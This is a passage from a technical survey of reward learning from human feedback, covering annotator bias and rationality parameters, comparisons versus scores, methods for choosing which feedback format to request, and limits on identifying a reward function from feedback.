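A single β describes random mistakes, which become rarer as they become more serious. But many human errors are systematic, and asking more people does not correct an error that most of them share. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

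Suppose that annotators pick the worse answer 60 per cent of the time on some type of question, but the learner assumes they do so only 10 per cent of the time. The calculated gain is still 0.531 bits per comparison, but the real gain is −1.05 bits because, on average, the responses make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Lowering β for every annotation makes the learned reward less certain but doesn't change which answer it favours. If three quarters of the comparisons favour the biased answer, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(3)/β in that answer's favour, which is positive for every positive β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports a language-model experiment on questions with a correct answer and a typically biased one. The biased answer was marked as preferred in three quarters of the training comparisons. Before this training, the model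 answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so about 2 per cent of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

Giving each annotation its own β raised accuracy to 67.6 per cent. Another language model estimated how likely it was that bias had produced each choice, and the more likely this was, the lower the β. The method depends on the judging model recognising the bias. Compared with a fixed β of 1, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the types of bias that the judging model identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point on those it identified with less than 55 per cent accuracy. The biased preferences were simulated, and real annotators' biases may be harder to spot.

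A single calibrated β can still help with some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route, or who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them. Calibration helped with the first two biases. For a person with both, it cut the normalised loss of reward from 0.37 to 0.11, close to the 0.05 achieved by a learner with an exact model of the biases. It didn't help with optimism, because the best-fitting β varied too much from one reward function to another. Optimism also distorts demonstrations, which require planning, but doesn't affect comparisons of two finished routes.

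A bias that the learner understands can even be useful. An annotator who is wrong 90 per cent of the time provides 0.531 bits per comparison to a learner that knows this, the same as one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a range of biases in small simulated worlds with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the type and strength of the bias, nearly every type had some setting that gave it more information than perfectly rational behaviour did. In their example, drivers who plan ahead merge in the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals the preference.

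Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the options, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the options are in value. But when Chan and colleagues had the learner treat a biased person's mistakes as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial belief.

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case an arbitrarily small error can cause a very large one. Their construction places the person's biases on exactly the actions the learner observes, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved that, under one assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at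 most 2/c times the average divergence between the assumed and real behaviour, where c is larger when the data determine the reward more sharply. The assumption is that making an option more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch away. Most people who prefer chocolate to vanilla would satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it fails. Their simulations, and demonstrations from real people in a game about landing a spacecraft, mostly supported the more optimistic result that small errors in the model lead to small errors in the reward.

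### Options the annotator never considered

Assuming the wrong choice set has much the same effect as a systematic bias. Suppose an annotator asked for a demonstration thinks only of A and B, and correctly produces the better one. The learner assumes they considered all four answers, so it calculates a gain of two bits and concludes that the answer is the best of the four. That conclusion is wrong half the time, and in those cases the learner has ruled out the true order. With the correct choice set, it would have gained one bit and kept the true order as a possibility.

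A learner that allows for annotator mistakes still greatly overestimates how much it learns, but one overlooked option can no longer make it rule out the truth. If it assumes that a demonstration is the best answer 70 per cent of the time, it calculates a gain of 0.643 bits, while the real gain is 0.082 bits.

Freedman and colleagues tested a realistic version of this in a grid with lava. Their simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the route, and so considered only routes that finished there. The learner treated the goal as just one source of reward among several, and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided both the goal and the lava. When the person demonstrated a long route through some lava, the learner inferred the wrong reward function and lost 0.666 in reward. Freedman and colleagues recommend erring toward an assumed choice set that is larger than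 the real one, as it was here, so following their advice reduces the danger but does not remove it.

The harm can grow when the learner also uses the faulty model to choose its questions. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* warns that this makes the method especially sensitive to a wrong model. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), maximising the calculated gain can favour questions that look highly informative under the assumed model but are less informative in practice. For example, a learner that overrates demonstrations will ask for more of them and then trust them too much.

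### When comparing beats scoring

Instead of choosing between two outputs, an annotator can score each one, for example from 0 to 100. Scores seem bound to carry more information than a choice, because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, and no such conversion can add information about the quantity being scored (a result in information theory called the data processing inequality).

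Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this argument assumes people compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. They tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, 100 workers either scored the items or compared them in pairs, choosing the larger or better one. Five of the tasks had known answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), an expanded account, gives revised error rates. The table adds how much information each response carries about which item is larger, assuming every pair is equally hard.

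| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when ordering by score | Bits from comparing | Bits from the order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 0.673 | 0.342 |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.443 | 0.342 |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 0.342 | 0.278 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 0.278 | 0.131 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 0.029 | 0.019 |

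The other two tasks had no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between workers. When comparing, workers disagreed less about the relevance of search results (31 against 35 per cent) but slightly more about advertising taglines (44 against 42 per cent). The differences between tasks are larger than most of the differences between formats, so an error rate measured on one task may be badly wrong for another.

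Workers finished the comparison version faster in all seven tasks. But these times are for whole tasks, and the comparison version grouped the items into pairs, so a single comparison may not take less time than a single score.

Ordering the scores also discards the distances between them, which may be useful. Shah and colleagues account for this with the Thurstone model, in which a comparison depends on the difference in quality between two items plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A score is the item's quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_c. With n responses spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is σ_c² · d/n for scores. For comparisons, it is proportional to σ² · d/n times a factor that depends on how widely the qualities vary relative to the noise.

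Both expressions contain d/n, so once there is enough data, collecting more doesn't change which format is better. That depends only on the noise levels and the spread of qualities. The proof doesn't determine the exact threshold. Even in the most favourable case, the 2014 bounds only guarantee that comparisons are better when the noise in scores is about nine times the noise in comparisons.

The experiments suggest that a much smaller difference can be enough. The researchers estimated the true quantities from the responses of five randomly chosen workers at a time. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had almost the same error rate, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, so scores were level or very slightly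 ahead. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

Scores are also less reliable when they come from several people, because people use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Some gave the lowest or highest score 10 per cent of the time and others 81 per cent. Annotators agreed more closely when they compared items instead of scoring them. Language models used as judges can show a similar pattern. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), ranking pieces of creative writing by a model's scores was 4.5 times as noisy as having the same model compare them directly.

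Comparisons can be more vulnerable to systematic bias, however. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a judging model had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model switched its preference to the rewritten answer about 35 per cent of the time when comparing, but only 9 per cent when scoring. They also gave models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. The models' scores tied at least 84 per cent of the time, but when comparing, they declared a tie in fewer than 8 per cent of cases and often chose by style. These judges were language models, and people may be less easily distracted. A trial that measures only the overall error rate could miss this bias, so it should include some pairs that differ only in style.

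## Choosing which format to ask for next

A learner that can calculate the expected information gain of any request can use it to decide what to ask for. Gains in every format are in bits, so the learner can compare them directly. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Within each format, find the request with the highest expected information gain, such as the best pair of outputs to compare.
2. Weigh each format's best gain against its cost to the annotator.
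3. Make the winning request.
4. Update the belief with the annotator's response.
5. Return to step 1 with the new belief.

Researchers call this procedure greedy because it optimizes only the next request. Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best series of requests is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also note that greedy selection by information gain is not guaranteed to come close to the best series.

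The best format to ask for can change as feedback comes in, as the example of four answers with 24 possible orders shows. Suppose the annotator never errs, and demonstrations and comparisons cost the same. The learner starts with a demonstration because it provides two bits, while a comparison provides one. If the annotator demonstrates A, a second demonstration would provide nothing, but comparing B with C would provide one bit. The learner therefore switches to comparisons, and needs 2.67 of them on average to put the other three answers in order. With comparisons alone, it would need 4.67 on average. The demonstration replaces two comparisons, so it would still be worth requesting if it cost more than one comparison but less than two.

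### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested this kind of selection in their three-colour grids, using four grids of 25 by 25 squares for learning and four for testing. In each of ten rounds, the learner asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, and could choose among ten pairs of start and goal squares in each learning grid. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early, and comparisons later. A learner that could use both formats ended up with fewer candidate reward functions, and lost less reward in the test grids, than one that used only demonstrations. It also reached those results in fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons.

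Although Jeon and colleagues recommend expected information gain, their experiment used a simpler rule. The simulated person never erred, so each response eliminated every candidate that conflicted with it. The learner picked the request that would leave the fewest candidates, using the average number left for a demonstration and the number left by whichever answer eliminated fewer for a comparison.

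This difference favours demonstrations. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and a comparison would leave either 40 or 60 of them. It would leave 52 on average, but the rule counts 60. The rule would therefore choose a demonstration that leaves 55 on average, even though the comparison leaves fewer.

The learner switched to comparisons despite this handicap, which makes the later part of the result more convincing. The handicap doesn't fully explain the earlier part, because demonstrations also made faster initial progress when the learner had only one format. But the whole pattern depends on a person who never makes mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be the better choice from the start when the annotator is less reliable.

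Bıyık and colleagues also recommend collecting demonstrations before comparisons, but for a different reason. In their method, the learner has no influence over which demonstrations it sees, but it does choose the comparisons. It can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations.

Suppose the learner of the 24 orders will get one demonstration and one comparison. If the demonstration comes first and shows that A is best, the learner can then compare B with C, for a total of three bits. If the comparison comes first, the learner might compare A with B. Half the time, the demonstration will then show that one of those two is best, which would have revealed the result of the comparison anyway, so the average total is 2.5 bits.

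Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that asking for demonstrations first always provides at least as much information as asking for comparisons first. The proof works for a single comparison. For a series, it assumes that greedy choices made after the demonstrations are at least as good as greedy choices made before them, which greedy selection doesn't guarantee. Their simulations still support starting with demonstrations. In four robot-control tasks, each run 100 times with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, the learned reward was consistently closer to the true reward when the demonstration came first, though the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm than asking for it last, especially when there were few comparisons.

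In another set of simulations, the learner did as well with one demonstration and 10 comparisons as with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. But with the arm, which is hard to control well, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot better at the task after the second method and preferred training it that way (p < 0.05 for both). They didn't find that method significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several complained that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

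The argument for collecting demonstrations before comparisons applies only when the learner has no control over the demonstrations. If the learner can choose where a demonstration starts, as in Jeon and colleagues' grids, earlier comparisons can help it choose. Bıyık and colleagues accept that the best order may then depend on how informative and costly each format is.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

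The study with the real arm used volume removal to choose the comparisons, the method that can give identical options the highest possible score. The reason is in its formula. Volume removal measures how much of the learner's belief a response is expected to eliminate before rescaling, which works out as

1 − Σ P(c)²,

where P(c) is the probability that the learner assigns to response c. The formula contains nothing about why the response is uncertain.

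If the annotator compares A with an exact copy of A, each option has a probability of one half, so the volume removal score is 0.5. Asking whether A is the best of the four answers scores 0.375, because the probabilities of yes and no are one quarter and three quarters. A learner using volume removal would therefore choose to compare A with itself. Expected information gain ranks the two requests correctly, with zero bits for the comparison and 0.811 bits for the question about the best answer.

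Volume removal would be even worse for choosing between formats. With K possible responses, the highest score is 1 − 1/K, so a format with more possible responses can score higher even if the responses are random. A demonstration chosen at random from 1,000 possible outputs scores 0.999, while a perfectly reliable comparison scores at most 0.5.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, testing 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with the real arm. In all three tasks, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer (p < 0.005). In simulation, information gain also led to faster learning, even when the annotator could answer "about equal". With that option, volume removal no longer gives identical outputs the top score, but it still favors close calls.

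### How INQUIRE selects a format

INQUIRE, a system by Fitzgerald and colleagues, chooses whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or binary feedback. The robot has to make each request from whatever starting state it is in.

1. Represent the belief with a sample of candidate reward functions, and generate a set of random outputs from the starting state.
2. Calculate exp(β × reward) for every output under every candidate. All four formats use these numbers, which keeps the computation manageable.
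3. Calculate the probability of each response to each possible request, and from these the expected information gain. With 100 outputs, there is one possible request for a demonstration, 100 for corrections, 100 for binary feedback and 4,950 for comparisons.
4. Take the best request in each format, divide its gain by the logarithm of the format's cost, and make the request with the highest result.
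5. Add the response to all the earlier ones. Then draw new candidates at random and adjust each of them, in small steps, to fit all the feedback so far.

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), a master's thesis by one of INQUIRE's developers, explains that the adjustment in the last step stops early to keep the candidates spread out. This differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, and it means that the learner's uncertainty, and so the gain it calculates, depends partly on a software setting.

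Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks with a teacher who never made random mistakes. The learner used a β of 20 for every format. The table shows which formats the learner requested when all of them were assumed to take the teacher equal effort.

| Task | Weights to learn | Formats requested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a hidden list of weights | 8 | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 requests, then comparisons |
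| Steering a simple robot to a goal | 8 | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | One demonstration, then mostly comparisons, with an occasional demonstration |
| Placing toppings on a pizza | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons |

Demonstrations were not available in the first task because they would have given away the answer. Adding costs made INQUIRE ask for more binary feedback, the lowest-cost format. It made these requests at the start of the robot-steering task, in the middle of the weight-estimation task, and throughout the spacecraft-landing task.

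The researchers compared INQUIRE with learners restricted to one format, and with an earlier method that always used three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Each learner made 20 requests. INQUIRE had the best average results across the tasks, and its advantage was clearest when all 20 requests started from the same state, where a second demonstration is likely to be almost identical to the first. When the starting state changes, a new demonstration can show what the person wants in a new situation, so a learner that uses only demonstrations is at less of a disadvantage.

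It is less clear how much of INQUIRE's success comes from switching formats. The earlier method chose its comparisons by volume removal, so INQUIRE had both better questions and a choice of formats. The learner restricted to comparisons is a fairer baseline, because it also used information gain. But when all formats were assumed to take equal effort, INQUIRE differed from that learner in two of the tasks only by starting with a demonstration. In those tasks, a fixed rule of one demonstration followed by well-chosen comparisons might have done just as well.

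The selections also depend on the outputs the learner considers. In later experiments by Callaghan, a similar learner mostly asked for demonstrations in simulated spacecraft landings, but used a wider mix of formats with real people. The difference came from the routes available to the learner, not from the people. To save time, the study with people had used a fixed store of routes instead of generating new ones, and repeating the simulations with that store produced much the same mix.

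### Correction probabilities that do not add up to one

For any request, the probabilities of all the possible responses should add up to one. In INQUIRE's published equation for corrections, they don't. The equation compares each possible correction only with the original output, so the probability of changing output q to output c is

exp(β · r(c)) / (exp(β · r(c)) + exp(β · r(q))).

This is the right probability for a comparison between c and q. But an annotator correcting q can choose among many outputs, and the equation compares each of them with q separately. The derivation in Callaghan's thesis doesn't rescale the results, although the derivation for binary feedback does.

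The effect on the calculated gain can be large. Suppose there are N outputs, all orderings are equally likely, and the annotator never errs. Each of the N − 1 alternatives beats the original with probability 1/2 and adds half a bit to the total. The calculated gain is therefore (N − 1)/2 bits, while the real gain from picking the best of N outputs is log₂ N bits.

| Outputs | Gain from the published equation, in bits | Real gain in bits |
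|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 6.64 |

The equation undervalues corrections when there are six or fewer outputs and overvalues them when there are seven or more. If INQUIRE's experiments used the equation as printed, this error could partly explain the long run of corrections in the first task. But an error of this size should have led INQUIRE to choose corrections in the other three tasks too, and it chose comparisons. The software may have rescaled the probabilities even though the equation doesn't.

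In later work, Callaghan solves the problem by dividing by the sum over every possible correction. But the original output then has no special place in the formula, so a correction has exactly the same calculated gain as a demonstration. This suits an annotator who is willing to rewrite the output completely, but INQUIRE's simulated teacher chose corrections that gained a lot of reward for a small change. A learner that treats such a correction as the best possible output will infer too much from it.

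### Weighing information against cost

Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost of binary feedback at 5, a comparison at 10, a correction at 15 and a demonstration at 20. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of people's time or effort. INQUIRE divides each format's information gain by the logarithm of its cost, which shrinks the cost differences between formats. The table shows what share of a demonstration's information a lower-cost format must provide to be chosen over the demonstration.

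| Format | Cost | Share needed when dividing by log cost | Share needed when dividing by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | 5 | 54% | 25% |
| Comparison | 10 | 77% | 50% |
| Correction | 15 | 90% | 75% |

An annotator could give four yes-or-no answers for the cost of one demonstration. Dividing by the logarithm ignores most of that advantage.

The four answers show what this can cost. Suppose the annotator never errs and says yes to the two best answers, and the learner can ask for binary feedback, comparisons or demonstrations. The first query provides 1 bit, 1 bit or 2 bits, respectively. If the learner divides these values by cost, it chooses binary feedback, which provides 0.2 bits per unit of cost, against 0.1 for the other two. The learner needs an average of 2.67 yes-or-no answers to identify the top two and then two comparisons to complete the order, for an average total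 cost of 33.3.

If the learner divides by the natural logarithm of the cost instead, the demonstration scores highest, at 0.67, against 0.62 for binary feedback and 0.43 for a comparison. After the demonstration, the learner needs 1.67 yes-or-no answers on average and one comparison. The total cost is 38.3, which is 15 per cent more for the same information.

The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of time. Suppose a yes or no takes 15 seconds and a demonstration takes five minutes. If time is measured in seconds, binary feedback needs 47 per cent of the demonstration's information for the learner to choose it. If time is measured in minutes, the yes or no takes 0.25 minutes. The logarithm of 0.25 is negative, so binary feedback gets a negative score and the learner never chooses it. Dividing by the time itself gives a threshold of 5 per cent in either unit.

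Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost from the gain, which also gives them a rule for when to stop asking. To do this, they have to convert the annotator's effort into bits. With the costs above, the demonstration is the best first request if a unit of cost is worth less than 0.067 bits, and binary feedback is better if it is worth more. Subtraction makes sense when the annotator's time has other uses and someone can say what it is worth. With a fixed annotation budget, dividing the gain by the cost is simpler and needs no conversion, but it is still a greedy rule and can miss the best series of requests.

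### Estimating the gain from past feedback

All these methods need a probability for every possible response before the learner asks. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) instead estimates each format's gain from the feedback that format has already produced. The paper's robot knows how to complete its task but not which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way. The robot repeats these steps until its budget runs out.

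1. Sort similar situations into groups, and sample more from the groups where the latest feedback differed most from what the robot had predicted.
2. Choose one format, and ask about all the sampled situations in that format.
3. Convert the response into labels that mark actions as safe, mildly harmful or severely harmful.
4. Train a classifier on all the labels so far, so that it can predict the harm in other situations.
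5. Record how far the classifier's predictions still differ from the labels, and use this as the new estimate of the format's gain.

The choice in step 2 depends on the estimated gain, the cost of the format and the probability that the person will respond in it. A bonus for rarely used formats keeps the robot trying them. The text describes a rule that favours high gains, but the printed formula divides by the gain, which would favour low ones. This is probably a misprint, because every estimate starts at zero and the formula would divide by zero in the first round.

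Estimating a format's information from past feedback requires no choice set or β for each format, but the estimate is slow to fall when the format can provide no more information. A robot using this estimate while ranking the four answers would learn two bits from the first demonstration, expect two more from a second, and learn nothing from it. The measure in step 5 is also ambiguous, because a large difference between labels and predictions could mean either that much of the feedback was unexpected or that the classifier failed to learn from it.

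In simulations of four tasks, Anand and Saisubramanian found that their method caused about as much harm as the best alternatives, or less. The alternatives included always asking for the lowest-cost format and using Ghosal and colleagues' method. Avoiding harm usually meant taking a longer route. In a city navigation task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all the true penalties.

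They also tried fixed pairs of formats, and found no order that was best everywhere. In one format, the person demonstrated a safe action, and the robot's planned action counted as unacceptable if it was different. Using this format before corrections worked better than using it afterwards in a box-pushing task, but worse in the task with vases. This is evidence against always asking for demonstrations first, though these demonstrations covered single actions, not whole routes.

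### Designs based on Fisher information

Expected information gain averages over everything the learner considers possible. Fisher information starts from the learner's current best estimate of the reward function, and measures how sharply the probabilities of the responses would change if the estimate changed slightly. Liu and colleagues describe its use in choosing comparisons for language models. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as correctness and length. The Fisher information in a comparison is then

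p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

where p is the estimated probability that the first answer wins and Δφ is the list of differences between the two answers' features. The product Δφ Δφᵀ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that records which combinations of features the comparison gives information about.

A good comparison has two answers with very different features and an uncertain winner. Identical answers provide no information, because Δφ is zero. Fisher information accounts for this, so it is safer than choosing by H(c) alone, another rule used for language models. Like volume removal, that rule can favor identical answers because their winner is uncertain.

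A learner can add the matrices of several comparisons, so it can plan a whole batch in advance. A common method, D-optimal design, picks the batch whose total matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if any combination of features remains untested. Suppose the features are correctness and length, and each comparison pairs two answers that are equally likely to win and differ in only one feature, by one unit. Two comparisons of length give a determinant of zero, while one of length and one of correctness give 0.0625. The learner therefore asks one question about each feature, without waiting for the first response.

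A disadvantage of this plan is that it depends on the current estimate. If the learner wrongly gives one answer a 99 per cent chance of winning, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even contest, so the design will tend to skip the comparison that could reveal the mistake. Expected information gain has the same problem if the learner's belief is overconfident, but it takes other possibilities into account if the belief still includes them. Language models add a practical difficulty because they represent answers with thousands of features. Mistral 7B uses 4,096, and each comparison tests only one combination of them, so without prior information the determinant stays at zero until there are at least 4,096 suitable comparisons.

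Another way to compare formats is by their Fisher information. Under the exponential choice rule, this equals β² times the variance of a feature across the choice set, with each option weighted by its probability of being chosen. With several features, the covariance matrix replaces the variance. Suppose the four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0 on a single feature, and β is 1. If the learner's estimate of that feature's weight is zero, a demonstration has a Fisher information of 1.25, while comparing the two extreme answers has 2.25. If the estimate is one, the demonstration has 0.62 and the best comparison has 0.42. The better format therefore depends on the learner's current estimate of how much the person cares about the feature.

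The language-model methods that Liu and colleagues survey use only comparisons, but some choose the annotator as well as the question. If one annotator's β is twice another's, a comparison between two evenly matched answers has four times the Fisher information when the more reliable annotator makes it. The Fisher information of a demonstration would also include a factor of β², but it depends on a variance over every text the annotator could have written, which the learner would have to estimate from a sample.

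## Deciding when a format has no more to teach

When a format stops producing useful information, more annotations of the same kind can still help if the reward functions the learner hasn't ruled out predict different response probabilities for at least one request in that format. Otherwise, no amount of data in that format can separate them, and the learner may need a different one.

An error-free annotator who only demonstrates the best of the four answers will never reveal the order of the other three, however many demonstrations they give. An annotator who compares answers correctly only 51 per cent of the time provides about 0.0003 bits per comparison, so learning the order is slow, but enough independent comparisons will still reveal it.

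A learner doesn't always need the information that a feedback format can never provide. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives a simple example. Adding ten points to the reward for every possible answer to one prompt changes no comparison or ranking, because these depend only on differences between rewards. The best answer also stays the same, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing about the ten points.

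### What unlimited feedback leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited feedback. They assume that an agent moves through a finite environment and earns a reward for each step, and that the learner knows exactly how the person's responses depend on the reward function, including β if the person makes mistakes.

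| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Error-free demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the demonstrations go |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shifts of reward between steps, how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes, and steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of whole routes | At least the overall scale, some shifts between steps, and steps the agent can never reach |
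| Noisy comparisons of whole routes | Some shifts between steps, and steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of routes | At least the overall scale and impossible steps, and more in some environments |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of routes | Only impossible steps |

Error-free demonstrations show which actions are best but not by how much, and they reveal little about places a good route never passes through. Noisy demonstrations reveal more because the person takes each available action some of the time, and takes the worse ones less often.

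Potential shaping shifts reward between steps. Suppose a route passes through a doorway. Adding five points for entering the doorway and subtracting five for leaving it doesn't change the route's total, ignoring discounting (which makes later rewards count for less). A person who plans ahead will therefore make the same choices, and comparisons of whole routes will come out the same. But comparing just the step into the doorway with some other step could reveal the extra five points.

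### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than error-free ones, and two answers are enough to see why. If A scores higher than B, an error-free annotator picks A every time, whether the gap is a tenth of a point or ten points. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A 73 per cent of the time if the gap is one point and 88 per cent if it is two. If A wins a share p of many independent comparisons, the gap is

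ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

The learner can work out the reward gap between A and B from how often the annotator picks A only if it knows β, which measures how consistently the annotator picks the option with the higher reward. If the annotator picks A 88 per cent of the time, the gap could be two points with a β of 1 or one point with a β of 2. Large gaps also take an enormous amount of data to measure. With a gap of ten points and a β of 1, the annotator picks B about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the learner cannot distinguish a gap of ten points from one of twenty with a few hundred responses.

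Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that language-model datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair of answers, which is not enough to tell how often the annotator would choose each answer. A learner can pool similar pairs, but its estimate of the gap between two answers then depends on which pairs it treats as similar. Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, but the choice about health advice matters far more.

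How much better one answer is than another matters when a model cannot improve everywhere at once. Suppose one model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 points, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. There is a proof that no training method can always find the best available model if its only data are error-free comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

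Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected these judgements for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and annotators reported that each took 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. However, the payments were hypothetical, and part of the improvement was to be expected because only the first model had learned from payment amounts.

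The limits also depend on how people make comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes that people prefer the behaviour that departs less from the best possible course, rather than the one with the higher total reward. Under that assumption, even error-free comparisons can identify the reward function well enough to find the best behaviour.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

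Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues found this is true of most formats when the agent stays in the same environment and always takes the best action. Error-free comparisons are an exception if outcomes depend on chance.

Suppose three outcomes score 10, 9 and 0 under one reward function and 10, 1 and 0 under another. Both functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so error-free comparisons of the outcomes cannot tell the functions apart. Suppose the agent can also either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst, which is worth five points on average. The certain outcome scores higher than the coin toss under the first function and lower under the second, so asking the person to choose between them would show which function fits their preferences.

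A change of environment can make harmless ambiguity about the reward function harmful. For example, a robot might have an even chance of falling whenever it crosses a bridge. One reward function gives 0 for a safe crossing and −10 for a fall, while another gives −10 for a safe crossing and 0 for a fall. Crossing is worth −5 on average under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If a detour is worth −3, it is the better route under both. If a handrail then reduces the chance of a fall to 10 per cent, crossing is worth −1 under the first reward function and −9 under the second, so the bridge is better only under the first. Comparing a safe crossing with a fall would have revealed the difference before the handrail was added.

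In principle, the solution is to collect feedback in several environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that infinitely many reward functions always fit the best behaviour in a single task, but two reward functions agree on the best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Larian and colleagues proved a related limit for every format. If the routes in one environment never differ in a feature that matters elsewhere, even unlimited feedback there cannot reveal how much the person cares about that feature.

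Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest in a small grid, but with unlimited data, comparisons did best, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two routes, while a demonstration only shows that the best route beats others from the same starting point. The advantage of comparisons over corrections depends on having several starting points, because with only one, a correction can link any two routes that a comparison can. Comparisons of language-model answers usually share a prompt, so they may not have this advantage over corrections.

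In another test, a teacher who knew the true reward function chose the most useful environments and annotations from a large set of small grids. The learner then lost no reward in ten new grids, whichever format the teacher used. With the same number of randomly chosen annotations, it still lost a substantial amount. A real learner doesn't know the true reward function, so it cannot choose this well, but the result shows how much the choice of environment can matter.

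Combining formats can also help. In the grid world used for *MAVRL*, numerical ratings identified the goal but showed little about its surroundings, while stops mainly showed what to avoid. A learner that combined these with demonstrations and comparisons closely recovered the original reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each settles something the other cannot. They add that most formats have similar gaps within one environment, so a new environment may help more than a new format.

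### Information gain and the value of information

Expected information gain counts every bit about the reward function, including bits that could never change what the system does. The value of information counts only the expected improvement in the system's decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, use it to decide when a patent examiner or medical reviewer should stop reading search results. Their formula for the expected value of perfect information also applies to reward learning:

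Σ p(θ) maxₐ r(a, θ) − maxₐ Σ p(θ) r(a, θ),

where p(θ) is the learner's belief and r(a, θ) is the reward for output a. The first term is the average reward if the system learns the true reward function before choosing an output. The second is the best average it can achieve without knowing. A real annotation is worth at most this difference, since it can't reveal more than the whole truth.

The learner that doesn't know whether the person wants correct answers or short ones gets one bit when the person compares a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one. If the learner can also answer "Cyril Ramaphosa", which is both short and correct, that bit is worthless because the same answer is best either way. If a question has no short correct answer, the learner must choose between correctness and brevity. It would average half a point by guessing and one point if it knew which the person wanted,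 so the same bit is worth half a point.

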